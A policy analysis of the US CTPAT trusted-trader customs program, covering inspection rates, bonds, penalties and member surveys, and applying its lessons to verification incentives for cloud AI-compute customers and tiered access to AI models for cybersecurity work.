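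Some large importers couldn't see the benefit either. Alexander (2007), in *Testimony of Mary Alexander*, told a House subcommittee that reduced inspections of ocean cargo were "not readily apparent" and "hard to verify". She chaired the Joint Industry Group, a coalition of large importers, carriers and other trading firms, and represented Panasonic, which brought in more than 20,000 containers a year. At that volume, an inspection rate of 2 percent instead of 6 percent would mean at least 800 fewer inspections a year, too many to put down to chance. Her group was asking Congress for better incentives, so it had a reason to play down the existing ones. Still, a firm of that size should have noticed a reduction as large as the one CBP later advertised.

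One possible explanation is that inspections rose for everyone. According to GAO, CBP was installing scanners in those years so that it could inspect a larger portion of commercial traffic. A member could therefore have been inspected more often than before it joined, but still less often than its competitors.

Membership doesn't reduce every kind of inspection. A lower CBP score does not bind other federal agencies, and GAO noted that the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration can inspect cargo by their own criteria. Inspections that CBP assigns at random, to find out what its scoring misses, would also fall on both members and non-members. If a non-member's 6 percent rate consisted of 3 points from CBP's security targeting and 3 points from everything else, a Tier 3 member that was 9 times less likely to face a security examination would still have a total rate of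 about 3.3 percent. CBP's claim would be true, but the importer's inspections would have fallen by less than half.

Members and non-members differ in what they ship and which routes they use, so CBP can inspect a larger share of members' shipments overall even if membership lowers the inspection rate on every route. Suppose membership halves the rate from 2 to 1 percent on a low-risk route and from 10 to 5 percent on a high-risk one. If 80 percent of members' cargo takes the high-risk route and only 20 percent of non-members' does, CBP inspects 4.2 percent of members' shipments and 3.6 percent of non-members'.

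A simple comparison could also overstate the program's effect, because a firm with a long clean record might have low scores without any deduction. GAO compared firms within each mode of transport but described no adjustment for route, goods or past compliance, so accurate data would not have fixed this problem.

CBP could avoid this problem by scoring each member's shipments with and without the deduction, then counting those that fall below the threshold only because of the deduction. This wouldn't require comparing members with other firms. The count would miss examinations that officers order for other reasons, but the deduction isn't meant to prevent those.

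A dedicated lane saves time only from the point where it begins. Suppose all trucks at a bridge wait 60 minutes in one line before the lanes divide, after which members spend 5 minutes in the FAST lane and other trucks spend 25 minutes in the ordinary lanes. The FAST lane is five times faster, but it shortens the whole crossing only from 85 minutes to 65, a saving of less than a quarter. If the shared line grows to two hours, the same 20 minutes is only about 14 percent of the trip. CBP can open another booth, but that won't help a truck still waiting in the shared line.

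According to GAO, some benefits are hard to measure and compare across ports because infrastructure differs so much between them. In 2017 CBP collected data only on CTPAT members' examination rates, hold rates and processing times. Processing time is a poor measure of front-of-line treatment because it starts when a shipment arrives or goes on hold, which may be well before the shipment joins the line for an examination. Examination rates are also a rough guide to cost because they count a quick scan the same as unloading a whole container.

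### Whether members respond to a reward they can't check

A firm decides whether to join based on the inspection rates it expects. Suppose the furniture importer reads that Tier 2 members are 3.5 times less likely to face an examination. If it fully believes this and values the saving at $43 a shipment, it needs about 700 shipments a year to cover its $30,000 in costs. If it thinks the claim has only an even chance of being true, and otherwise expects no reduction, it needs about 1,400. Doubt therefore first discourages smaller importers, who are also least able to resolve it by counting their own inspections.

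The promise seems to have drawn firms in. In early 2007 the University of Virginia surveyed CTPAT members for CBP, and 1,756 of the 6,000 invited companies completed the survey. Its summary, which Alexander attached to her testimony, ranks reducing the time and cost of getting cargo released as the most important potential benefit. But half of the companies had already put most or nearly all of the program's criteria in place before they applied. For them the extra cost of joining was probably low, so even an uncertain reward could be worth it. The survey covered only members, so it leaves out firms that doubted the promise and didn't join.

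Membership kept growing even though the evidence for the main reward was poor. CBP had certified 4,153 companies by late 2004 and 7,948 by the end of 2007, and the program had 11,490 members in September 2016. Trade officials interviewed by GAO for its 2017 review generally spoke well of the program, although some wanted more benefits. This growth doesn't prove that the reward attracted firms, since firms also join because their customers want them to.

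The change in membership is consistent with the doubts. Importers, which have the most to gain from a lower risk score, fell from 37 percent of members in 2016 (about 4,250) to 30 percent in August 2025 (about 3,300), while the number of other members rose by a few hundred. Mergers, expulsions or the stricter security criteria of 2020 could also explain the fall, so it is weak evidence about inspections.

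Some of the other rewards are much easier for members to check:

| Reward | Who can get it | What the member can see |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk score | Importers, with larger deductions in higher tiers | How often CBP inspects it, but not its scores or the rate it would otherwise face |
| FAST lane | Validated trucking companies | How much faster its lane moves than the others |
| Front of the line | Members whose cargo CBP examines | The total delay, but usually not whose cargo it passed |
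| Early release of unexamined containers | Tier 2 and 3 importers in Importer Self-Assessment | Which containers leave the port early |
| AQUA Lane | Qualifying shipping lines | Whether unloading starts before clearance |
| Priority after a disruption | All members | Nothing until there is a disruption |

Firms have tended to praise the rewards they can see. Alexander called FAST lanes the only real benefit evident at the time. CBP officials told GAO that shipping lines liked the AQUA Lane and wanted it at more ports. A shipping line can judge the lane's value without CBP's statistics by comparing the time unloading began with the time CBP cleared the ship.

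A member that can't tell whether CBP inspects it less often also doesn't know what it would lose if it were suspended, so it has less reason to keep up its security work. By contrast, a trucking company that is suspended and has to go back to the ordinary lanes notices the loss on its next trip.

CBP has considered giving members better information. In 2015 a member proposed that CBP calculate how much money members save through fewer examinations, and CBP began collecting the data in fiscal 2016. After the Dashboard's problems emerged, officials told GAO they would have to check the data before going further.

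A yearly statement showing each member how many examinations the deduction had spared it would be more useful than an average for the whole program. But a smuggler inside a member firm could use the statement to learn how CBP scores that firm's cargo. An annual total reveals little about any one shipment if the firm has 5,000 of them, but it might reveal a good deal if the firm has only 20. CBP could therefore limit the statements to larger importers or report small firms' results in groups.

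## Lower bonds, lighter penalties and pressure from buyers

Financial rewards are easier for firms to check than reduced inspections. Any importer can look up the size of its customs bond, but CTPAT members can't see how many inspections they have avoided. A customs agency can ask a trusted firm for a smaller guarantee, settle its penalties for less, or audit it less often. CTPAT does little of this. Thousands of firms have joined anyway, many because a customer insisted.

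### How CBP sets the size of a bond

A customs bond is a promise by a surety, a specialized insurer, to pay CBP if an importer fails to pay its duties or breaks customs law. The surety can then try to recover the money from the importer, so the bond protects the government rather than the importer. A commercial importer generally can't get its goods released without a bond. Mondaq's *Bond Insufficiency Notices Are at an All-Time High* says the requirement applies to shipments worth more than $2,500.

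Most regular importers buy a continuous bond, which covers all their shipments for a year. Mondaq's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The New Customs Enforcement Realities*, an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives the usual formula:

bond = 10% × duties, taxes and fees over the past 12 months

The minimum bond is $50,000. CBP rounds the calculated amount up to the next $10,000 for bonds of up to $100,000 and to the next $100,000 for larger ones.

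Suppose the furniture importer brings in $5 million of goods a year. At an average duty of 3 percent it owes $150,000, and 10 percent of that is $15,000, so it needs only the minimum bond of $50,000. If new tariffs raise the average duty to 25 percent, it owes $1.25 million. Ten percent of that is $125,000, which CBP rounds up to $200,000, so the bond quadruples even though the importer brings in the same amount of goods.

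Many importers' customs bonds became too small in 2025 and 2026, when President Trump raised tariffs. CBP reviews continuous bonds every month and sends an insufficiency notice to any importer whose bond is too small. The importer can't collect its freight until it buys a bigger one. Newsquawk's *US customs tells CNBC that for fiscal 2025 it has identified 27,479* (2026) reports that CBP found 27,479 insufficiencies that year, worth nearly $3.6 billion. That was double the 2019 level and an average of about $131,000 each. Trade experts quoted in News Express' *Trump tariffs leave importers with record-breaking $3.5 billion US customs bond funding* said that bonds now range from the $50,000 minimum to as much as $450 million.

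In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. *How Tariff Changes Are Driving Up U.S. Customs Bond Requirements* (2026), by the insurance broker Trucordia, recounts that the administration quickly imposed others under a different statute. Bonds don't necessarily shrink as soon as a tariff ends, because the twelve-month total used to set them still includes the old duties.

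The surety's fee is usually the smaller part of the cost. If it charges 1 percent of the bond a year, the furniture importer's fee rises from $500 to $2,000. Sureties have also begun asking for more collateral, in cash or as a bank's letter of credit, even from importers with strong compliance records. If the surety wants the full $200,000 in cash, and the importer could have earned 8 percent on that money, the importer loses another $16,000 a year. The fee and the lost earnings total $18,000 a year, more than half of what CTPAT membership costs in the earlier examples.

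### Which programs lower the guarantee

The EU offers this reward to some trusted traders. Importers there can often pay their duties after customs releases the goods if they give customs a guarantee covering what they owe. Article 95 of the Union Customs Code, the EU's main customs law, gives authorized economic operators for customs simplifications the right to a reduced guarantee for duties they already owe, which the Code's implementing rules set at 30 percent of the normal amount. The EU's other trusted status, for security and safety, is the closer counterpart of CTPAT and does not carry this right.

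Authorities can cut the guarantee to 50 percent, 30 percent or nothing for duties that may fall due later, such as those on goods in a customs warehouse. A trader can qualify without trusted status by passing tests of its records and finances.

The yearly saving on duties already owed is

0.7 × duty owed at any one time × yearly cost of the guarantee, as a percentage

Suppose an EU furniture importer owes €400,000 at any one time, and trusted status cuts its guarantee from that amount to €120,000. If a guarantee costs 4 percent a year, counting the bank's fee and the credit it uses up, the importer saves €11,200 a year. It would have to owe about €1.07 million at any one time for this saving alone to cover €30,000 in yearly membership costs.

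The firms that gain most from lower guarantees differ from those that gain most from fewer inspections. A firm that ships 5,000 duty-free containers a year would save nothing on its guarantee, while one that ships 200 containers of heavily taxed goods might save a lot. A cloud provider that asks new customers for deposits could lower them for verified customers, who would save more the larger their bills were.

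CTPAT does not lower members' bonds. *Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program* (Gina, Farrelly and colleagues, 2021), a study for DHS by the consulting firm CT Strategies, lists the program's advertised benefits, and a lower bond is not among them. A Tier 3 furniture importer would need the same $200,000 bond as a non-member. If CBP cut members' bonds to 30 percent of the formula, the importer would need only the $50,000 minimum and save $13,500 a year in fees and collateral.

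CBP has a good reason not to accept smaller guarantees from CTPAT members. The program's criteria are about security, and a firm with good security can still go bankrupt. The EU checks an applicant's solvency before giving it trusted status, so it has some evidence that the firm will pay. CBP would need a similar check before it could safely lower its guarantees.

US policy is moving toward larger bonds. In Executive Order 14411, signed in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told DHS to raise the minimum bond for importers and to stop foreign importers from relying on continuous bonds unless they can show that the revenue is fully protected. The same paragraph would require foreign importers to obtain CTPAT validation or use a customs broker that has it. Both conditions apply, so validation alone would not exempt a foreign importer from the limit on continuous bonds. Morrison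 Foerster's *New Executive Order Signals Broad Customs Enforcement Overhaul* (2026) notes that the order creates no new legal obligations for importers by itself and depends on later action by the agencies.

### Penalties and audits

CBP often reduces ("mitigates") the penalties it assesses, and it can reduce them further for trusted firms. It has done so for the Importer Security Filing, the data that importers must send before a container is loaded onto a ship to the United States. An importer that files late or wrongly faces a claim of $5,000 against its bond. CBP's 2009 guidelines allowed it to settle a first offense that did no harm to law enforcement for $1,000 to $2,000, with up to 50 percent off that for Tier 2 and Tier 3 members. The discount is worth at most $1,000 on such an offense, so even an importer that received it every year would recover only a small part of its membership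 costs.

Trump's order would leave less room for such discounts. It gives DHS 90 days to take steps toward a minimum payment of at least 50 percent of the assessed penalty, with an exception only for national security, and toward ending mitigation for repeat offenders. If CBP assessed a $100,000 penalty that it would otherwise have settled for $40,000 with a non-member and $20,000 with a member, both would have to pay at least $50,000. The member's advantage would disappear unless CBP assessed members a smaller penalty. The EU has no common discount, because each member state sets its own customs penalties.

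CTPAT importers can also avoid some audits by joining the CTPAT Trade Compliance Program, formerly Importer Self-Assessment. CBP removes these importers from its comprehensive audit pool but can still audit them on a single issue. If an importer faces a 2 percent chance of a comprehensive audit each year, and an audit would cost it $150,000 in staff time and lawyers' fees, the relief is worth $3,000 a year. In return, the importer has to test its own compliance, which could easily cost more.

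This reward may become more valuable, because the order also directs DHS to increase audits. If the importer's chance of an audit rose to 10 percent, the relief would be worth $15,000. But DHS must also sort all importers into risk tiers by their compliance history and audit results. If CBP treats a careful non-member leniently because of its tier, that firm has less reason to join.

CBP may add another kind of reward. Thomson Reuters' *CBP major overhaul import disclosure requirements* reports that the agency is considering different treatment for CTPAT-validated importers under possible new disclosure rules. The more demanding those rules are, the more valuable a partial exemption would be.

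### What members said in surveys

Researchers have surveyed CTPAT members three times, in 2007, 2010 and 2020. Diop and Hartman (2007) report the first survey in *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Cost/Benefit Survey*. About 29 percent of the invited firms responded, but 378 of the responses were incomplete, so about 23 percent answered the whole questionnaire.

After a pilot with 60 members, the researchers interviewed 30 of the firms that had not responded. Twelve did not remember receiving the invitation, and nine remembered it but had chosen not to take part. The survey's stated margin of error, 2 percentage points, allows for chance but not for differences between firms that answer and firms that don't.

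Firms spent an average of $38,471 on improving physical security, such as fences, cameras and locks, when they joined CTPAT. Importers' total yearly spending on supply chain security averaged $35,006 in the last full year before they joined and $66,353 in 2005. The increase of about $31,000 doesn't measure the cost of CTPAT alone, since some firms would have spent more on security after 2001 anyway. The figures are also rough, because the researchers told firms in the main survey to estimate after very few firms in the pilot could give exact amounts.

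Importers rated reducing supply chain disruptions as the most important reason to join. A University of Virginia press release (2007) described these as disruptions caused by a terrorist attack and said that several managers also mentioned patriotism. Among other members, such as truckers and brokers, 62 percent said they joined mainly because business partners required it. Firms rated lower insurance rates last among the listed benefits.

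About 35 percent of importers said that membership had reduced their inspections, by an average of 52 percent. If the other importers saw no change, the average reduction for all of them was about 18 percent. That is far below the reduction of at least 75 percent implied by CBP's later claim to Congress, but importers compare their inspections with their own past, while CBP compares members with non-members.

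Among importers with more than three years in the program, 43 percent reported fewer inspections, compared with 27 percent of those with less than two. CBP gives larger reductions after validation, which takes time, so one would expect this gap if the reward worked. But the gap could also have arisen because importers that saw no improvement left the program.

In Hartman's survey, 32.6 percent of firms said the benefits of membership outweighed the costs, 24.2 percent said they were about the same, and 26.4 percent said it was too early to tell. In *C-TPAT Strengthens Ability to Manage Supply Chain* (2007), U.S. Customs and Border Protection combined the first two groups and announced that the benefits equaled or exceeded the costs for 56.8 percent of members. Hartman went further in the university's release, describing the message from most companies as "well worth it". His survey supports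 that for only a third of them, because a firm whose benefits just match its costs would be no worse off outside the program.

The University of Virginia repeated the survey in 2010, when 3,901 firms took part, more than twice as many as in 2007. The program had also grown over that time.

For the 2021 study, Gina and colleagues sent a 70-question survey to 9,907 contacts during 2020, and 3,279 (33 percent) completed it. This time 51 percent said the benefits outweighed the costs, and about three in ten said the two were equal. A quarter reported substantial costs for physical security, and more than 70 percent found validation at least somewhat challenging. Importers cared most about fewer examinations, less targeting and front-of-the-line treatment, but some members complained that they had seen no relief from examinations and that the FAST lanes were congested.

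Much of the rise from 33 to 51 percent may be due to the program being new in 2007. The average respondent that year had been a member for 2.6 years, and a quarter had not yet decided whether the benefits outweighed the costs. If those firms had later divided in the same proportions as the rest, 44 percent of all firms would have said that the benefits outweighed the costs, which would account for more than half of the rise without any change in the rewards.

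Firms leaving the program could account for some of the rest. Suppose 100 firms join, and 40 gain while 60 lose. If half of the losers leave, 40 of the remaining 70 firms, or 57 percent, will report a gain, although nobody's experience has improved. The share of members who had never considered leaving fell from 92 percent in 2007 to 83 percent in 2020, which would be odd if the program had become much more rewarding, though long-standing members have had more time to consider leaving.

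All three surveys went only to members, not to firms that had stayed out or left. They can therefore show that many members are satisfied, but not whether joining would be worthwhile for an importer that is not a member.

### When customers require membership

DC Velocity's *It may not be perfect, but C-TPAT's here to stay* described in the program's first four years how CBP relied on importers' bargaining power to spread CTPAT to their suppliers. Applicants must make sure that their partners are secure, according to ASIS International's *Moving Cargo Securely* (2010). Visiting every trucking company and warehouse is expensive, while asking whether they belong to CTPAT costs almost nothing. Diop and Hartman's team interviewed a small group of members before the 2007 survey, and all the importers among them used CTPAT certification to screen business partners. Once many importers do this,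 a trucker that hasn't joined loses customers, however good its security is.

Suppose a trucking company has $3 million in annual revenue, 40 percent of it from customers that require membership. At a 5 percent profit margin, that work earns $60,000 a year in profit. The company would pay $30,000 a year for membership to keep that work, even if the FAST lanes saved it no time. A smaller company with $200,000 of such work would make only $10,000 from it and would do better to give up those customers, unless it could join for much less or raise its prices.

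Gina and colleagues found that pressure from buyers was strongest among truckers on the Canadian and Mexican borders, mainly because of the car industry. Car makers keep few parts in stock and need predictable deliveries, so their contracts often require truckers to be CTPAT members. Gina and colleagues warn that truckers who leave the program could face a "catastrophic effect on their bottom line". Importers risk much less, because they usually work with several truckers and can replace one that drops out. Truckers were the members most likely to say they would lose a lot of business by leaving, and importers were the least likely.

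A trucker's decision to stay is therefore weak evidence that it values what CBP offers, because it may be staying to keep its customers.

Membership also brings new customers to only a minority of non-importers. In the 2007 survey, 17 percent of them said joining had brought them more customers, with an average increase of 35 percent. Another 69 percent said their number of customers had stayed the same, as one would expect if most of their competitors were certified too.

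Pressure from buyers makes expulsion a stronger threat, because a trucker that loses its status may also lose its largest customer. But CBP could be reluctant to suspend a trucker over a minor problem, because suspension might put the trucker out of business. Buyers' requirements also bring in firms that join only because a contract requires it. Those firms have reason to do just enough to pass validation, and an importer that relies on the certificate may stop checking them.

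The US government is about to impose a similar requirement by law. In November 2026, CBP published an interim final rule on foreign importers, meaning those without enough American ownership or property to count as US importers. Starting January 5, 2027, a foreign importer must have CTPAT validation or use a licensed customs broker that has it, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Customs Issues Interim Final Rule Updating Requirements for Importers of Record* (2026). Only Canadian companies can currently join CTPAT as foreign importers, so the rest will need a validated broker.

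Only 643 of about 3,100 brokers are validated. CBP estimates that roughly a third of foreign importers will have to change brokers, according to Kelley Drye's *CBP Issues New Requirements For Foreign Importers Of Record And Customs Brokers* (2026). Validated brokers will gain customers that their competitors can't legally serve in the same way. Access to those customers is probably worth far more to a broker than anything on CTPAT's list of benefits. The program is still nominally voluntary, but brokers without validation will lose business.

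CBP adopted the rule mainly because it has trouble collecting duties. Braumiller Group's *The Foreign IOR Rule* (2026) reports that foreign importers outside CTPAT owed $1.01 billion in unpaid bills in February 2026. CBP recovered 3.1 percent of the lost revenue its audits had found among foreign importers since 2020, compared with 15.2 percent for US importers. Validation tests seals and warehouses, so it is an odd way to address unpaid bills. It may still help if it puts a licensed broker, which could lose its business, between CBP and an importer that could disappear.

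### Why the first members joined

Buyers' requirements can't explain why the first members joined, since few customers could have asked for a certificate that hardly any firm had. *Why be first if it doesn't pay?* (Ni, Melnyk and colleagues, 2016) uses prospect theory to explain why firms joined early when, as the title suggests, they got no financial payoff. Prospect theory is the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky decisions. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and tend to give small probabilities too much weight.

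For example, suppose a terrorist attack through an importer's containers would cost it $10 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, so spending $30,000 a year to remove the risk would lose money on average. But a manager who treats the chance as 1 in 200 sees an expected loss of $50,000 a year and joins. The importers in the 2007 survey, who put avoiding disruption first, fit this account reasonably well. So does Gina and colleagues' observation that patriotism and corporate citizenship often motivated early members, while newer ones focus more on measurable returns.

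Some early members might also have joined because they expected the benefits to outweigh the costs. Melnyk, Ritchie and Calantone (2013), in *The Case of the C-TPAT Border Security Initiative*, found that early adopters were typically large firms, and they contrast this with innovations that firms adopt for economic reasons. But large importers also tend to save the most by joining, so they might have joined first even if they cared only about money. The study sampled only firms that had joined, which makes it harder to tell the two explanations apart.

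A lack of visible financial gains would not prove that early members lost money. In the earlier example, an importer with 5,000 shipments gained $170,000 a year from membership. If its sales were $1 billion, that gain would equal 0.017 percent of sales, far too little to distinguish from the effects of ordinary changes in prices, demand and shipping costs in its accounts.

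## Faster provisioning and larger allocations for verified cloud customers

A car maker can push a trucking company to join CTPAT by refusing to hire it otherwise. Few people would put that pressure on a start-up that rents AI chips, so its cloud provider would have to offer it something for completing pre-verification. The provider could approve its quotas sooner, grant it larger ones, give it priority in a shortage, or require a smaller prepayment. Several providers could also agree to accept the same check. These rewards will attract customers only if unverified customers now have trouble getting the same treatment and can't get it by spending more.

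At a hypothetical rate of $3 per chip-hour, renting the start-up's 512 chips for 30 days, or 368,640 chip-hours, would cost about $1.1 million.

### Faster approval of quotas

Amazon's cloud business approves many small quota increases automatically and passes larger ones to support staff. Google Cloud doesn't let free-trial accounts use GPUs, the chips most AI developers rent. For a new customer, getting eight chips is therefore a nuisance, but getting 512 may involve a wait of uncertain length. The large providers don't appear to publish how long these decisions take, so this section has to use an example to show the value of a shorter wait.

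Suppose the start-up pays its 20 employees a total of $16,000 per working day, and a quarter of them can do nothing useful until the chips arrive. Each day of waiting then costs $4,000. If pre-verification takes $6,000 worth of staff and lawyers' time and cuts the decision from three days to none, the start-up saves $12,000 on a single request, twice what it spent. If pre-verification saves only one day, the start-up needs two requests a year to recover the cost. But it could avoid most of the loss for free by asking three days earlier. Faster approval mainly helps customers who can't plan ahead, such as a company whose product suddenly becomes popular.

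This reward takes the provider little extra work, since it only does some of the checking earlier, so a provider will also offer it to any customer worth keeping. An account manager can push through a quota for a firm that spends $1 million a month without asking who owns it. Egan and Heim noted that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a provider's sales team, and that developers who need thousands of GPUs have to ask well in advance because GPUs are scarce. Faster quota approval would therefore save customers of that size little time.

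### Larger quotas

A quota limits how much a provider can lose to a customer that doesn't pay. A thief who rents 512 chips with a stolen card and runs them for three days before the provider notices uses $110,592 worth of computing time. With a quota of eight chips, the thief could use only $1,728 worth in that time. Small starting quotas also protect honest customers from large bills caused by programming mistakes.

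A small quota burdens the start-up much more than a slow decision does. With 64 chips instead of 512, a job planned for one month would take at least eight. Getting all 512 could decide whether the project happens.

The provider would bear the cost of any fraud that a larger quota made possible, but it could gain from the checks. If one in 200 new accounts that ask for 512 chips is fraudulent, the expected loss is about $550 per request, and a check that stopped half of the fraud would save about $280. The provider would come out ahead on any check that cost less than that, even without counting the customers it won by offering larger quotas.

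A customer that has paid $50,000 a month for a year has already given the provider good evidence that it pays its bills, so the provider can raise its quota without learning anything about its owners. Pre-verification would therefore matter most to new customers with large needs and no payment record. These include many honest start-ups, but also front companies recently registered to get chips. A check designed to catch stolen cards would not distinguish between them, so the provider would also have to look into ownership, which costs more and does less to protect its revenue.

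### Priority during shortages

Providers deal with shortages largely by selling reservations. Amazon's Capacity Blocks, introduced in 2023, initially let a customer reserve up to 512 GPUs for up to 14 days, paid in full at booking. Customers who want guaranteed capacity for longer usually sign contracts for a year or more. In a bad shortage, a start-up without a contract can wait weeks for GPUs, so priority access would appeal to it.

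But the provider would have to give up money to offer it. If the start-up will pay $3 per chip-hour and another customer offers $3.50, choosing the verified start-up costs the provider $184,320 over the month. If prices are fixed, the provider loses nothing directly, but other customers, possibly including its largest accounts, wait longer. A provider would normally put customers with long contracts first, because those contracts help it finance the chips.

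A provider could instead reserve some chips for verified customers. Suppose it has 20,000 chips and reserves 1,000, which stand idle a tenth of the time because too few verified customers want them. At $3 per chip-hour, the provider loses $7,200 a day, or about $2.6 million a year. It would probably raise prices to recover the money, so verified customers would end up paying for the benefit themselves.

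A cheaper version would use verification only to break ties between customers offering the same price for the same period. That would cost the provider almost nothing, but a customer couldn't predict how often it would help. Like front-of-line treatment at customs, it would also be worth less as more firms qualified.

### Smaller deposits and prepayments

Some providers let established customers pay by invoice after use, while new customers often pay by card or buy credits in advance. Reservations can require full payment before the work starts. Suppose the start-up has to pay its $1.1 million two months before a one-month rental, while a trusted customer pays a month after the rental ends. At a 12 percent annual cost of capital, paying four months earlier adds about $44,000, more than seven times the $6,000 the start-up would spend on pre-verification.

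Of the rewards that involve payment or waiting, this one is the easiest for a customer to value, since the customer can compare the two payment schedules. It is also the hardest to justify on the basis of identity checks because, as with customs bonds, knowing who owns a firm doesn't show that it can pay. If 2 percent of such start-ups went bankrupt before paying, the provider would lose an average of $22,000 per rental. The loss would be smaller if the chips would otherwise have sat idle, and larger if the provider had turned away a paying customer.

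Prepayment also discourages customers from reserving chips they don't end up using. Checking a start-up's owners in January doesn't help a provider predict whether the start-up will still want its chips in June. The provider would therefore need a credit check too, and any customer that passed it could reasonably be invoiced, verified or not. Verification could earn a smaller reduction in prepayment, because a verified customer is less likely to disappear.

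### One verification for several providers

A customer that approaches four providers might have to prove its identity four times. If each check cost $6,000, one shared check would save the customer $18,000. The real saving is probably smaller because, as Egan and Heim point out, companies already gather much of this information for their banks. If every check after the first cost only $1,000, sharing would save $3,000. Many small customers use only one provider, and the largest negotiate with each provider separately. A shared check would suit mid-sized firms that often move work to whichever provider has chips.

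AI developers have shown that one check can work on rival clouds. Anthropic verifies firms that want to use its Claude models for sensitive security work. According to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a verified firm can link its accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The firm proves it controls each account by running a command or creating a special role in it, and Anthropic can then apply the firm's status to Claude there. The cloud providers don't have to check the firm again, but the status only changes what the firm may do with Claude. It doesn't raise the firm's chip quota or let it pay by invoice.

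The arrangement works because one company sets the rules for its own product on all three clouds. Competing companies needn't accept each other's decisions. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher reports that Anthropic verified them immediately, while OpenAI's program kept rejecting them even after they passed its identity check. One user's complaint doesn't show how common this is, and the two companies may have had different requirements.

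A provider that accepted another's check would also take on the risk that the check was poor. If a front company got past the first provider, the second would lose the computing time and might have to answer to regulators. It would want compensation for bad checks or the right to repeat checks itself, and the more often it repeated them, the less the customer would save.

### What researchers proposed for KYC

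Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal did not offer verified customers faster provisioning or larger allocations. Above a compute threshold, initially set near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, providers would have to collect a company's registration papers, a list of its directors, and its owners' names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could track each customer's total use. Egan and Heim suggested warning customers at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cutting off access for those who reached it without completing the checks.

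They expected few customers to end up near the threshold, because most use far less compute than it takes to train a leading model and a handful use at least that much. A compulsory scheme is therefore cheap, since only the handful must comply. The same split is a problem for a voluntary program, because the customers a government most wants to identify already have a sales team looking after them, while those that would welcome a bigger quota mostly use too little compute to cause concern.

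*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud providers four jobs: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those that break the rules. It argues that providers could probably learn to distinguish training a large model from everyday use of it without looking at a customer's data. The paper treats these jobs as legal obligations. A provider could turn the first into a reward by giving verified customers stronger protection for their models, but customers with valuable models can usually buy better security anyway.

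In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. It could have exempted providers that ran adequate programs for deterring abuse, which came closer to an incentive, though for providers rather than customers. Two later proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also rely mainly on obligations.

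Customers are most likely to object on privacy grounds. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all build AI models or have close ties to companies that do, so a start-up that describes its next project to its provider could be informing a rival. Egan and Heim reply that providers don't need to see code or data, because chip-hours, the type of cluster and the way the chips are connected already give a rough idea of what a customer is doing. This information works well for measuring use but less well for checking a stated purpose. The same cluster could train a model for designing medicines or one for designing toxins, and the usage totals might look alike. An outside certifier could hold the project description and tell the provider only whether the customer had passed.

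One of the two main worries about competition is that the cost of checks favors large providers. Heim and colleagues expect the effect to be limited, because their rules would cover only providers able to support large-scale AI work and customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That reasoning doesn't apply to a voluntary program, which would attract much smaller customers. If a check cost $500, it would equal 0.05 percent of a $1 million order but 5 percent of a $10,000 order, so a small provider with small customers would have more trouble affording it.

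The other worry is that competing providers could break antitrust law by exchanging customer information. Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on this, and noted that the antitrust agencies had accepted well-designed sharing of cyber threat information. They also suggested private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both of their lists without revealing the rest. Two providers could use it to spot a customer splitting its work between them. A simpler solution for a shared status is to let the customer carry its own certificate, so the providers don't need to exchange anything.

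### Verified access to restricted AI models

AI developers have given customers a reason to get verified by withholding capabilities they want. The latest models can find software flaws, which helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them. OpenAI's general models therefore have filters that block most cybersecurity prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. A company that tests its clients' networks might find such a model nearly useless without special status.

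OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to give stronger proof that they defend systems. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red access. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October.

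| Program and tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work, such as analyzing malware |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on more models, including the flagship Astra, and access to a specialized cyber model |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, and finding and confirming flaws |
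| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests and the development of attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids |

The checks get stricter as the rewards grow. For Daybreak Blue, an individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and members who don't meet the key requirement return to standard access.

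For Red Team Access, Anthropic expects a small testing firm without recognized industry credentials to have been registered for at least a year. It must also have at least two testers with professional certificates and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. Every Red Team organization must attest that it runs background checks and uses devices it controls. Like CTPAT's criteria, these requirements cover the applicant's own security as well as its identity. A criminal could gain access through a verified firm with weak passwords, much as a smuggler could hide drugs in a careless importer's containers.

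Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but in late 2026 Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. An applicant that qualifies for a lower tier gets that access while waiting for the higher one. CBP similarly gives a firm the small Tier 1 deduction before visiting it.

The programs continue to monitor customers after approval. By default, Anthropic stores members' prompts and the model's responses to look for misuse, though some organizations are exempt. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the storage period for its most capable security models as 30 days. This monitoring is a cheaper, more frequent counterpart to validation, but a customer with confidential clients may see the storage as one of the main drawbacks of joining.

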